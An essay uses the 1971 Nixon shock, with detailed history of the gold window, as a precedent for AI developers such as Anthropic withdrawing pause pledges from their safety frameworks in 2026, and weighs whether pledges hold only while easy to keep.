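# The Nixon Shock as a Precedent for AI Developers Withdrawing Safety Commitments

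## The two promises and the claim that links them

On 15 August 1971, President Richard Nixon announced on television and radio that the United States would stop exchanging dollars for gold. Until then, foreign governments and central banks could exchange dollars for gold at the US Treasury at 35 dollars an ounce. In *President Nixon's Address Announcing his New Economic Policy, The Challenge of Peace* (1971), Nixon said he had directed the Treasury Secretary to "suspend temporarily the convertibility of the dollar". No later administration lifted the suspension. He also announced a 90-day freeze on wages and prices and a 10 percent tax on imports. The monetary system that rested on the promise to exchange dollars for gold broke up soon after the speech, and historians call the episode the Nixon shock.

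On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, withdrew a promise of its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the 2023 "pause pledge", under which Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a set of measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and a separate, more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). In July, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported that a review panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, a group campaigning on AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

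The Nixon Shock and AI developers' withdrawal of safety commitments can both be read as proof that powerful actors keep their pledges only while doing so is easy. Whether 1971 supports that reading of AI developers depends on what the US government and the developers had each promised, and to whom.

### What the United States promised

Delegates from forty-four countries agreed on the postwar monetary system at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in 1944. Member countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, with room to adjust in exceptional situations, and the United States fixed the dollar to gold. The system came into operation in 1958, according to Ghizoni's *Nixon Ends Convertibility of U.S. Dollars to Gold and Announces Wage/Price Controls*, an essay for the Federal Reserve's history site. From then on, countries settled international accounts in dollars. The United States was responsible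 for keeping the price of gold at 35 dollars an ounce and managing the supply of dollars so that foreigners remained confident they could convert their dollars to gold.

A dollar became a claim on gold when a foreign central bank acquired it. Suppose a West German machine maker earned 35 million dollars from American customers. It needed marks to pay its workers, so it sold the dollars to its bank. The German central bank had committed to holding the mark at a fixed rate, so it bought any dollars that would otherwise have pushed the mark above that rate. Once it owned the 35 million dollars, it could keep them as reserves, normally in interest-paying US government securities, or exchange them at the Treasury for a million ounces of gold.

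The machine maker could not exchange dollars for gold. Encyclopedia of Money's *Dollar Crisis of 1971* (2010) notes that only foreign central banks and governments could do so, and that holders inside the United States had lost the right in the 1930s. In what follows, convertibility means this narrow promise to foreign official holders, and the gold window means the Treasury's facility for honouring it. The promise therefore had few beneficiaries, and they were governments that dealt with Washington over defence and trade as well as money. It was easy to keep as long as they preferred dollars to gold, which they did in the early years because Europe and Japan were still rebuilding and wanted dollars to buy American goods. Judging whether the United States was keeping its word also took no expertise, since the Treasury either handed over the gold or did not.

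### What an AI developer promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing for and managing catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. The announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* (2023), defined catastrophic risks as those where a model directly causes large-scale devastation, either through misuse or by acting autonomously against its makers' intentions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. It also notes that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

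The core of a framework is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer promises to have safeguard Y in place if a model can do X, and to delay release or further development if Y is not ready. X is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

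Most of the safeguards either stop users from getting dangerous help out of the model or stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights need protecting because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

Larkfield, an invented developer, has a framework with a threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it by taking control of a regional power company's network without human help in at least two out of ten attempts. Running that trial properly takes weeks and an expensive replica of the network, so Larkfield starts with a cheap screen of forty hacking exercises, each far easier than taking over the network. Its framework requires the full trial once a model solves twenty. Larkfield leaves this margin deliberately, because a model that looks harmless under one set of prompts may do much better with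 other prompts or more tools, a problem Karnofsky raises about all such tests.

Larkfield's spring model solves six exercises, and the company releases it as usual. The autumn model solves thirty-one. Staff check that it has not memorised published solutions, then run the full trial. The model takes control of the replica four times in ten, which crosses the threshold. The framework now requires storage for the weights that a criminal gang could not break into, and filters that a hired team of outside attackers cannot get around in three weeks. The storage passes inspection, but the attackers get around the filters on the fourth day.

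At this point the last clause of the commitment, "or we will wait", takes effect. Larkfield's engineers think better filters will take four months. In the second month, a rival with no such rule releases an equally capable model, and Larkfield's customers start to leave. Up to the fourth day of the attack, keeping the promise had required some testing and engineering. From then on, keeping it means losing revenue, and perhaps staff and investors, for as long as the wait lasts.

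Larkfield also chose the threshold, ran the tests, hired the attackers and can rewrite the framework. The gold promise had no equivalent. A French central banker who asked for gold and got none knew that the promise had failed, whereas an outsider may never learn that a model came close to a threshold, and insiders acting in good faith may not know whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic describes such a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot confidently claim that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Laboratory studies might settle the question, but they take so long that stronger models are available before the results arrive.

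The frameworks also differed in how much they promised, so developers with looser commitments had less to break. When Karnofsky compared them in September 2024, OpenAI's policy barred releasing a model at its "high" risk level and further developing one at "critical", with risk measured after safeguards in both cases. Anthropic committed to pausing as needed to meet its standards. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and safeguards but mostly planned to decide case by case which safeguards each threshold would require, and it kept the option of adding testing protocols where a stricter policy would have required a halt.

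### Two versions of the claim

The claim that pledges last only while they are easy to keep has a strong and a weak version, and the evidence bears on them differently. In the strong version, a powerful actor drops a pledge as soon as keeping it requires a large sacrifice. In the weak version, it drops the pledge when it would lose more by keeping it than by breaking it. The losses from keeping a promise are what the promiser gives up over a given period to honour it, chiefly gold and freedom in economic policy for the United States, and four months of sales for Larkfield. The losses from breaking it are to the promiser's reputation, legal position, finances or cooperation with others.

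Suppose waiting would cost Larkfield 400 million dollars. If breaking the pledge would cost it 900 million in cancelled contracts and departing staff, the strong version predicts that Larkfield releases the model anyway, and the weak version predicts that it waits. If breaking the pledge would cost only 100 million, both versions predict release, so Larkfield's decision wouldn't help us choose between them. We learn which version is right from cases where keeping and breaking a pledge are both expensive. The difference also matters in practice, because a voluntary safety commitment is worthless in the situation it exists for if the strong version is right, but can hold under the weak version if someone makes it expensive enough to break.

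The weak version risks becoming true by definition. If an actor keeps a promise that hurts its interests, a defender of the claim can always reply that breaking it would have hurt them more. Testing the claim requires estimating the harm from each choice independently of the outcome, preferably using what people knew before the decision. Such estimates are feasible for gold reserves but much harder for a company's reputation.

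In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher puts much of the blame on a system in which companies write their own safety rules and then grade themselves. That is one reason companies can break their commitments with little consequence, so it fits the weak version of the claim better than the strong one. Gallagher also argues that any company that pauses loses ground to competitors who will not, and that the pressure to weaken commitments rises with the commercial stakes, which sounds more like the strong version.

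Both versions of the claim concern the burden of keeping a promise and leave motives open. Nixon spoke of defending the dollar against speculators. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Either explanation may be sincere, but that does not settle whether the burden drove the decision. Anthropic's argument also suggests a rival hypothesis, that a company might withdraw a promise because it no longer thinks the promise serves its purpose, even if the promise were easy to keep. Evidence that Anthropic's promise was easy to keep in early 2026 would support that hypothesis and count against the claim.

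The claim is also limited to whether promises bind, and a company can show restraint without one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026 so that its safeguards could keep up. This came nine months after the pause pledge had ended, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by chief executive Amodei (2026), presents the company's measures as voluntary. Without a pledge, however, outsiders cannot count on such restraint in advance.

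### What the analogy needs

One historical case can suggest a mechanism but cannot establish a general rule. The 1971 case is also a biased sample, because it became famous for a broken promise, while promises that governments kept to their own disadvantage get far less attention. The comparison with AI safety frameworks appears to be new, and no established body of research supports it. It holds only if both cases share four elements: a promise that others relied on, a growing burden in keeping it, a unilateral exit, and few consequences for the party that withdrew.

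Reliance on the gold promise is easy to show, since central banks held dollars instead of gold partly because the Treasury would exchange one for the other. For Anthropic, the evidence of reliance is conflicting testimony. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had based important decisions on promises the company then broke. Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity on the day of the change, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That warning amounts to an escape clause, a condition stated in advance under which a promise lapses. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to the commitments. A commenter on his post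 recalls several years of conversations with Anthropic employees in which nobody described the commitment as depending on what other companies did. Both accounts can be accurate, since people may have relied on a firmer promise than the written one, and staff may have encouraged them to.

The two cases differ most visibly in the growing burden of keeping the promise. By the end of the 1960s foreigners held more dollars than the United States had gold to cover, as Ghizoni recounts, and the drain on the reserves was documented. Anthropic's burden was largely a forecast. The company reports that it met the safeguards required so far at reasonable cost, and that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the others continue, has not yet arisen. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors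 were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* relays. An actor can rationally abandon a commitment before the burden materializes, but then the explanation rests on what it expected, which outsiders find harder to check than the size of a gold reserve.

Nixon and Anthropic could each withdraw their promise unilaterally. Nixon made his decision with fifteen advisers over a weekend at Camp David, and no foreign government had a vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to represent its public mission. No customer, regulator or rival had a vote in Anthropic's case.

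The light penalty afterwards is the least certain of the four, for 1971 as much as for 2026. The reviewers whose verdict Axios reported accused the developers of "moving the goalposts", but ranked Anthropic first in the same index, with a C+. That does not look like a heavy penalty, but it came only five months after the withdrawal, and the damage from August 1971 took years to appear. If that damage turns out to have been large, the precedent would give developers a reason to keep their word.

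## How the promise of gold became expensive

At the end of 1959, the US Treasury held more than twice the gold it needed to redeem every dollar held by foreign governments and central banks. By late July 1971, it had enough for at most 70% of such dollars. In the years between, four administrations sold gold, taxed and restricted Americans' dealings abroad, borrowed foreign currencies, and pressed allies to keep dollars they might have exchanged for gold. The promise to pay gold at $35 an ounce formally remained in place, but fewer people could rely on it.

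### Gold against dollars

The coverage ratio is the US gold stock, valued at 35 dollars an ounce, divided by the dollars held by foreign official institutions. At 100 percent, the Treasury would have exactly enough gold to redeem them all. For 1959 to 1966, the holdings in the table are these institutions' short-term dollar claims, as reported in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Bulletin* (1971). The 1962 gold figure comes from the State Department's *Official Gold and Dollar Holdings of Selected Countries* (February 1963). The 1968 holdings are a round number from two U.S. Treasury (1968) letters to Congress, so the last ratio is rough.

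| Date | US gold stock (billion dollars) | Foreign official dollar holdings (billion dollars) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1959 | 19.5 | 9.15 | 213% |
| End of 1962 | 16.0 | 11.95 | 134% |
| End of 1966 | about 13 | 12.0 | about 108% |
| February to March 1968 | just under 11 | about 15 | about 73% |

On 26 July 1971 the Treasury reported a gold stock of 10.5 billion dollars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had first claim on about half a billion of that, as Joanne Gowa notes in *The President, Policy Implementation, and the Short Road to Camp David*, a chapter of her book *Closing the Gold Window*. The flight from the dollar that spring had pushed foreign official dollar holdings well above their early 1968 level, at which the gold would have covered 70 percent of them.

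Private foreigners held dollars too, and any they sold to their central banks became claims on the Treasury's gold. According to *Intervention during the Bretton Woods Era*, foreign claims on the United States, including these private dollars, exceeded the gold stock by 1961.

Coverage fell below 100 percent at some point in 1966 or 1967, and from then on each central bank that exchanged dollars for gold left those that waited worse off. At the end of 1962, if central banks had exchanged 5 billion dollars, the Treasury would have had 11 billion in gold against about 7 billion in remaining claims, and coverage would have risen from 134 to 158 percent. The same exchange in March 1968 would have left 6 billion in gold against 10 billion in claims, and coverage would have dropped from 73 to 60 percent.

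### Triffin's dilemma

The system itself caused part of this decline. As trade grew, countries wanted bigger reserves to settle their accounts, and the supply of gold grew too slowly to provide them, so they held more dollars instead. Those dollars reached foreign central banks because Americans, including the US military, were spending, lending and investing more abroad than foreigners sent back.

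The economist Robert Triffin saw that this arrangement could not last. If the United States stopped the outflow of dollars, other countries would run short of reserves and trade would suffer. If it let the outflow continue, claims on the gold would outgrow the gold, and holders would begin to doubt that the Treasury could pay. Even if foreign central banks had never exchanged a dollar for gold, adding a billion dollars a year to their 1959 holdings would have reduced coverage from 213 percent to 138 percent after five years and to 102 percent after ten.

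Raising the price of gold would have restored the cover immediately, since at 70 dollars an ounce the stock of July 1971 would have been worth 21 billion. But the United States had promised to sell gold at a fixed price. Anyone who had kept dollars because of that promise would have lost by doing so, and would have had reason to expect a second rise. Presidents also thought devaluation would finish them politically. Gowa quotes Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger, who recalled that Kennedy used to say the two things that scared him most were nuclear war and the payments deficit.

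The United States preferred a third option, a new reserve asset that the IMF would create and countries could hold alongside gold and dollars. Governments agreed on one, the special drawing right, but the Europeans resisted issuing large amounts because this would help finance American deficits. The IMF did not distribute any until 1970.

How much of the trouble the Triffin dilemma caused is open to dispute. IMF figures from the 1960s, which compare reserves with imports, show no general shortage of reserves; the countries running low were mainly the United States and Britain. The outflow of dollars also depended on policy, not just on the world's demand for reserves. US inflation rose in the second half of the decade, which made American goods less competitive and dollars less attractive to hold. If the dilemma was the main cause, the promise was always going to become too hard to keep,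 but if inflation was, the United States made its own promise harder to keep, and its claim that it had to break the promise deserves less sympathy.

### Borrowed time

Officials in the early 1960s did not think the US payments deficit was permanent. They blamed it on Europe's postwar recovery and the expense of keeping troops abroad, so temporary measures looked sensible, as *US Intervention during the Bretton Woods Era, 1962–1973* explains. In 1963 the Brookings Institution, at the administration's request, projected that the 1968 balance on trade, government payments and long-term investment would fall between a surplus of $1.9 billion and a deficit of $600 million. The 1967 balance was a deficit of $2.1 billion.

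The most straightforward measures restricted Americans and those who did business with them. In 1961 the government cut the allowance for goods that tourists bought abroad from $500 to $100, and required countries receiving US development aid to spend more of it on American products. In 1963 it taxed foreigners who borrowed in the US market, and in 1965 it extended the tax to bank loans of a year or more. By then it was also limiting the growth of bank lending to foreigners and issuing guidelines to companies that wanted to build plants overseas. Most of these controls began as temporary measures, but the government tightened several when it renewed them. None removed the cause of the outflow, so the deficit would have returned if the controls had been repealed.

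The Federal Reserve added its own device, the currency swap. Suppose the exchange rate was four marks to the dollar and the Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, had 100 million dollars more than it wanted. The Federal Reserve lent the Bundesbank 100 million dollars, the Bundesbank lent the Federal Reserve 400 million marks, and both agreed to reverse the loans later at the same rate. The Federal Reserve then used the marks to buy the Bundesbank's unwanted dollars. The Bundesbank still held 100 million dollars, but the Federal Reserve had to take them back at four marks each, so the Bundesbank had no reason to exchange them for gold in the meantime.

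The Federal Reserve had to repay each swap in foreign currency. If the mark rose by 5 percent before a swap ended, buying 400 million marks would cost it 105 million dollars rather than 100 million. The arrangement therefore moved the risk of a weaker dollar from the foreign central bank to the United States, and each swap gave only months of relief. The Federal Reserve opened the first line with the Bank of France in March 1962, and by December it had nine, worth up to 900 million dollars. Ghizoni describes how a small, short-term facility grew into a large, intermediate-term one that the Federal Reserve was still using in August 1971.

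When swaps fell due and the dollars had not returned to the United States, the Treasury raised the foreign currency it needed by selling Roosa bonds, named after the Treasury official Robert Roosa. These were longer-term US government securities, payable in marks, Swiss francs or other foreign currencies, and central banks bought them. The amount outstanding rose from 251 million dollars in 1962 to 1.2 billion in 1965, and peaked at 1.75 billion in 1969. Delaying repayment cost the Treasury money when those currencies rose against the dollar. West Germany raised the value of the mark in October 1969, which according to the U.S. Treasury added 84 million dollars to what it owed on bonds held by Germany. Switzerland's revaluation in May 1971 added another 28 million. American taxpayers bore these losses, which were small compared with the value of the gold the bonds had kept in the vaults.

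The stopgaps may have done more harm indirectly. *Federal Reserve Policy and Bretton Woods* (Bordo and Humpage, 2014) argues that these measures, meant to protect the gold promise, helped to end it. On this account, they made the Treasury responsible for the dollar's foreign position and left the Federal Reserve free to concentrate on the domestic economy. With less outside pressure, the Federal Reserve found it easier to follow the inflationary policies that eventually destroyed the system.

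### The Gold Pool and the second price

On 20 October 1960 the price of gold in London, the main private market, jumped to 40 dollars an ounce. A private price that far above the official 35 dollars was a public sign that buyers had lost confidence in the dollar. It also tempted central banks to buy gold in Washington and sell it in London at a profit of five dollars an ounce.

In November 1961 eight central banks formed the London Gold Pool to hold down the price of gold. Whenever private demand pushed the price up, the members sold gold from a common stock. The United States came to supply about 60 percent of that gold, and the other members often replaced their share by buying from the Treasury, so the United States lost more gold than its formal quota suggested. Anyone who expected the official price to rise could buy at close to 35 dollars an ounce and would lose little if the price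 did not rise.

The pool worked for six years. Then Britain devalued the pound in late 1967, buyers rushed into gold, and the pool's cost rose sharply. The U.S. Treasury recorded net gold sales of $879 million in 1967 and $835 million in 1968 to Britain, where the pool traded. Together these made up four-fifths of net U.S. gold sales to foreign countries in those two years. Much of the gold sold to Britain presumably went on to private buyers in London. France left the pool, and by March 1968 the remaining members were selling gold to buyers who were betting that the pool would soon have to stop.

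Washington had been trying to show that it would keep its pledge to exchange foreign central banks' dollars for gold. The law required part of the gold stock to back banknotes circulating at home, and the Johnson administration asked Congress to lift that requirement so that the whole stock could back the pledge. Some legislators wanted conditions. One proposed amendment would have denied gold to countries that let their citizens trade in it, and another would have set some aside as a strategic reserve. In the U.S. Treasury letters, Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler and Federal Reserve chairman William McChesney Martin urged the House banking committee to reject both. They wrote that a limit applied to even one country "would call the basic validity of the pledge itself into question". Other holders would fear they were next and hurry to convert their dollars.

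Within weeks the administration was narrowing the arrangement anyway. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, warned President Johnson in a memorandum that "the moment of truth is close upon us". London's gold market closed. In an announcement reproduced by the World Gold Council, the United States insisted that the closure did not change its commitment to monetary authorities. On 16 and 17 March the governors of the main Western central banks, except France's, met in Washington and ended the gold pool, as recorded in the World Gold Council's *Washington Communique* (1968).

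Gold now had two prices. Central banks still dealt with one another at 35 dollars an ounce, while supply and demand set the price on the private market. The governors also agreed not to sell official gold privately, so central banks could not profit by buying at one price and selling at the other. The reform put little burden on the United States, because it stopped the losses in London at once. Part of the burden fell on private buyers, who could no longer get gold at 35 dollars, and on the other central banks, which gave up the chance to sell at a better price. The arrangement lasted three years and five months.

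The United States had never extended its written promise to private buyers, so it did not break that promise when the pool closed in March 1968. But the closure ended a wider assurance, because for six years the pool had in effect offered the official price to anyone who could trade in London.

### French gold and German restraint

From 1965, under President Charles de Gaulle, France had a policy of exchanging its dollars for gold. It added more than 100 million ounces to its gold reserves between the end of 1960 and the end of 1967. Americans have often held France partly responsible for the collapse of the Bretton Woods system. In *France and the Bretton Woods International Monetary System 1960 to 1968*, Bordo, Simard and White instead interpret the conversions as tactical threats in a campaign to make the United States negotiate a reform. They trace the strategy to French ideas from between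 the wars and to a French plan of 1943.

The Treasury met each French request for gold, selling France 601 million dollars' worth in 1966. Then the unrest of 1968 set off a run on the franc, and France had to sell reserves to defend it. The United States bought back 600 million dollars' worth of gold that year and 325 million the next. A hostile creditor could speed up the drain on American reserves, but French purchases alone do not explain why it continued.

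West Germany could have done more damage but chose not to. American troops stationed there bought marks with dollars that ended up at the Bundesbank, and Washington worried that this was draining American gold reserves. On 30 March 1967 the bank's president, Karl Blessing (1967), wrote to Martin that the Bundesbank had not exchanged any of the dollars from Germany's surpluses for Treasury gold in recent years. He said its gold reserves had grown mainly through purchases from the IMF and its share in the Gold Pool. It had held back to support monetary cooperation and avoid disturbing the markets, and he assured Martin that it would continue to do so.

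Blessing later regretted the letter. According to the Bundesbank's *From our archive*, he told the magazine *Der Spiegel* in an interview published in May 1971 that he felt personally to blame and that the Bundesbank should have rigorously converted its dollars. He had feared that the Americans would withdraw their troops from Germany if it did. Historians disagree about how much he conceded. Hubert Zimmermann thinks the Bundesbank lost an important part of its monetary autonomy because of the letter. Heide-Irene Schmidt replies that the letter described what the bank was already doing, and that Germany had no interest in destabilising the system.

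Whichever of them is right, the restraint was expensive. When the mark rose by 9.3 percent in October 1969, every billion dollars in the German reserves lost about 340 million marks of its value at home. Interest on the dollars made up some of that, but gold would have kept its dollar price and gained enormously after 1971. According to the U.S. Treasury, the United States made no net gold sales to West Germany from 1966 to June 1971, and bought 500 million dollars' worth from it in 1969. A government institution thus kept its pledge after it had become expensive, which counts against the strong version of the claim. It fits the weak version well, because Blessing himself believed that Germany might lose its military protection if it broke with Washington.

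The United States gave up almost nothing for the letter. Eleven months later, Fowler and Martin warned Congress that denying gold to a single country would destroy confidence in the pledge. The warning seems at odds with the letter, in which one of the most important holders had already agreed not to ask Martin for any gold. But Germany's agreement, unlike a refusal by the United States, was voluntary, at least on paper.

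### The flight from the dollar

After 1968 the pressure eased because the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation at home. The higher returns drew dollars from foreign central banks back to the United States, and Europeans who had complained of having too many dollars began to complain of a shortage. When the American economy went into recession in 1970, the Federal Reserve cut rates and dollars flowed abroad again.

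By the spring of 1971, according to Gowa, investors were moving money because they expected the dollar to fall, as well as to earn higher interest. Early in May, four West German research institutes recommended raising the value of the mark, which gave investors a reason to buy marks before the price rose. On 5 May the Bundesbank took in a billion dollars in one hour, and Germany closed its currency markets. A few days later it let the mark float, meaning that it stopped buying dollars to hold the exchange rate. The Netherlands also floated its currency, while Austria and Switzerland revalued theirs. Later that month the United States announced that in April it had imported more goods than it exported, ending a long run of surpluses.

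The Treasury tried to absorb some of the dollars flowing abroad by selling special dollar securities to foreign official holders. The amount outstanding rose from $2.5 billion at the end of May to $7.5 billion at the end of July. The securities gave central banks an alternative to exchanging their dollars for gold. Unlike Roosa bonds, they were payable in dollars, so the buyer bore the loss if the dollar fell.

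### What keeping the promise had cost

Between the end of 1959 and July 1971, the US gold stock fell by 9 billion dollars, or 46 percent. Each sale also cancelled a debt, because the Treasury received a dollar claim for each dollar's worth of gold it sold. Its only loss of wealth was the difference between 35 dollars per ounce and what the gold was really worth. At the 40 dollars per ounce that London buyers briefly paid in 1960, the loss on all 257 million ounces would have been about 1.3 billion dollars. The gold mattered more as the means of keeping the promise to exchange dollars for gold, and each sale left less for future exchanges.

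The United States also taxed foreign borrowing, limited lending and investment, and lost money on Roosa bonds. This record counts against the strong version of the claim, that a powerful actor drops its pledge once keeping it requires a large sacrifice. The United States saw the problem by 1960 and bore rising costs for more than ten years. It could have closed the gold window after the London panic of 1960 or when the Gold Pool failed in March 1968, but both times it accepted further costs to keep the window open.

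The United States was more reluctant to give up growth and employment, and whether it ever did so for the sake of gold is contested. On one reading, the Federal Reserve of 1959 to 1965 behaved much like a central bank under the old gold standard, raising interest rates when the balance of payments worsened. The economist Allan Meltzer, quoted in the epigraph to *Intervention during the Bretton Woods Era*, found "little evidence" of any systematic effort to fit monetary policy to a fixed exchange rate. The Federal Reserve's main interest rate did not pass 3 percent until late 1963, which supports Meltzer's view, at least for the Kennedy years. The monetary options that Nixon's advisers gave him in June 1969 included neither slowing the economy nor restraining foreign policy. A defender of the strong version can fairly say that the United States made only the sacrifices it could tolerate and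 had ruled out the largest one in advance.

Allies also made the promise easier to keep by holding back from converting their dollars into gold. The right to convert was the Europeans' only serious leverage, but Gowa argues that they knew using it on a large scale would turn it into "a de facto impossibility", because Washington would stop paying. The Nixon administration's growing reliance on its creditors' fear of that outcome became unmistakable in April 1969, when it began relaxing the capital controls that had been protecting the gold.

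The United States did pay out gold for a decade, but that record overstates what full convertibility would have cost. Central banks that insisted on gold still got it. In the second quarter of 1971, France took 282 million dollars' worth, Belgium 110 million and Switzerland 50 million, out of net sales to foreign countries of 445 million. West Germany took none, though it had absorbed more than twice that total in dollars in a single hour on 5 May.

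## The decision of August 1971

On 7 May 1971, two days after Germany closed its currency markets, Treasury Secretary John Connally told the press that the United States was not considering any change in its gold policy. The next day the Treasury prepared a confidential paper, "Contingency", which proposed using the crisis to win a lasting improvement in the US balance of payments. The measures included suspending the dollar's convertibility into gold, restricting trade and cutting American forces in Europe and Japan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Volume Summary*, a guide to the State Department's published records of the period.

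Connally could hardly have announced that the Treasury was reviewing its promise to convert dollars into gold, because any hint of a review would have led central banks to convert their dollars. Suppose a central bank held 350 million dollars and learned that the United States might raise the gold price from 35 to 38 dollars an ounce. If it converted at once, it would own ten million ounces, worth 380 million dollars after the increase, instead of the 350 million it would have if it waited. The administration therefore had a reason not to consult the governments that relied on the promise, and even to mislead them.

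### Planning the exit

Suspending convertibility had been an option since Nixon's first months in office. In June 1969 a committee under Paul Volcker, the Treasury's under secretary for monetary affairs, offered him three options: raise the price of gold, suspend convertibility at once, or negotiate gradual reform with other countries. Gowa, in *The President, Policy Implementation, and the Short Road to Camp David*, argues that the first two were included only to make negotiation look like a choice. Nixon chose negotiation, but the committee had also said that events might "perhaps soon" justify suspension.

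In the spring of 1971 Volcker and John Petty, an assistant secretary, began planning the suspension of gold convertibility. They considered whether to warn foreign governments, whether Volcker should already be on his way to Europe when the news broke, and whether to act over a three-day weekend. They also wanted wage and price controls and a budget cut alongside the suspension, so that foreign governments would not think they were bearing the full burden of correcting the dollar.

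Connally set out his own version for Nixon on 2 August, in a conversation on the White House tapes that the Nixon Foundation has transcribed. He said most people thought the gold reserve should not fall below $10 billion, and told Nixon, "We can stop convertibility very easy, by just saying so." He proposed to let the dollar float, tax all imports at 10 percent until other countries renegotiated their exchange rates, and combine the foreign and domestic measures so that they would "shield each other".

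The reserve reached that floor within days. Britain and France converted 800 million dollars into gold to repay the IMF, and Belgium and the Netherlands asked the United States to settle its swaps. On 6 August a congressional subcommittee urged the administration to suspend gold payments if it could not lower the dollar another way. On 12 August Connally, on holiday in Texas, telephoned Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, and said there was no panic but "we're losing the initiative". By that evening, according to the diary entry in the Nixon Library's *August 12, 1971*, Nixon and Connally had decided to go ahead with the whole package and take their advisers to Camp David to work out the details.

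### What the British asked for

In some accounts, a British request was the final prompt for the decision. One, published by the Nixon Foundation, says that the British ambassador went to the Treasury in the second week of August and asked it to convert 3 billion dollars into gold, as "cover" for Britain's dollar assets. Gowa describes a milder request, made on 13 August, for the United States to guarantee part of Britain's dollar holdings at the existing exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. She adds that exactly what the British wanted, and for how much, remains in dispute.

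Converting 3 billion dollars into gold would have used about 30 percent of the US gold stock immediately, while guaranteeing the dollars' value would have used none. If the United States had guaranteed the full amount and the dollar had then fallen 8 percent against the pound, it would have owed Britain about 260 million dollars. A government that asks for a guarantee is also offering to keep its dollars, which Washington had wanted its allies to do all along.

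Whichever version is right, the timing makes it unlikely that Britain's request forced Nixon to act. Connally had described the main parts of the package on 2 August. If Gowa's date is correct, the request came the day after Connally and Nixon had agreed to go ahead. Haldeman's notes of the debate at Camp David include a briefing by Volcker on that day's gold losses but don't mention Britain. The request may still have strengthened Connally's case that other holders of dollars would soon ask for gold.

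### The alternatives

Raising the gold price would have kept the gold window open, but on worse terms for those who had trusted the old price. Volcker's committee opposed this in 1969 because it expected other countries to devalue in step, cancelling the benefit to American exporters. Raising the price would also have required a vote in a Democratic-controlled Congress, and the committee warned that ordinary people associated devaluation with "inflation, broken promises, and monetary instability". Arthur Burns, then a White House counsellor, disagreed. He thought other countries would accept a devaluation and that Nixon could blame it on his Democratic predecessors if he acted early, but Nixon thought devaluation would be politically suicidal.

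Higher interest rates would have drawn dollars back to the United States, as they had in 1969, but would also have slowed growth. Nixon would not consider raising them. When someone brought up the balance of payments at a meeting in November 1970, he "exploded", by one account, and complained that "nobody worries about 8 percent unemployment". The package of August 1971 instead combined tax cuts to stimulate the economy with a freeze to hold prices down in the meantime. That autumn Nixon was pressing Burns, by then chairman of the Federal Reserve, to expand the money supply faster.

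Another option for the United States was to persuade Germany and Japan to raise the value of their currencies. Officials still disagreed years later about whether it had seriously tried. Charles Coombs of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York said that nobody had approached the Japanese. A Treasury official called this "inconceivable", and a member of the Council of Economic Advisers recalled telling them "in no uncertain terms" that the yen had to change. Gowa thinks foreign governments heard several American policies at once. In May 1971, for example, the Treasury rebuked a State Department official for saying publicly that the yen was undervalued. Volcker doubted that revaluations would be large enough, and feared that each one would encourage investors to sell dollars and buy whichever currency looked likely to rise next.

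On the 12 August tape, Nixon himself described the option of announcing only the wage and price freeze, seeing whether it steadied the dollar, and then settling the international problem by negotiation "rather than on, unilaterally closing the gold window". Burns took a similar plan to Camp David the next day.

### The argument at Camp David

The first session began at 3:15 on Friday 13 August and lasted almost four hours. Haldeman's notes, in the *H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection* (1971), are the fullest record of it. Besides Connally, Volcker and Burns, the main participants were the budget director George Shultz, the economic advisers Paul McCracken and Herbert Stein, and Peter Peterson, who advised Nixon on international economics. No one from the State Department or the National Security Council attended, and their staffs apparently did not know about the meeting. Nixon forbade telephone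 calls except to get information.

Burns supported the freeze, the spending cuts and the import tax, and argued that they made it unnecessary to close the gold window. He said they would "electrify the world" and stop the flight from the dollar. Volcker could go abroad to explain them and start negotiating exchange rates while the Treasury kept exchanging dollars for gold. If speculators attacked the dollar anyway, Nixon could close the window the next day.

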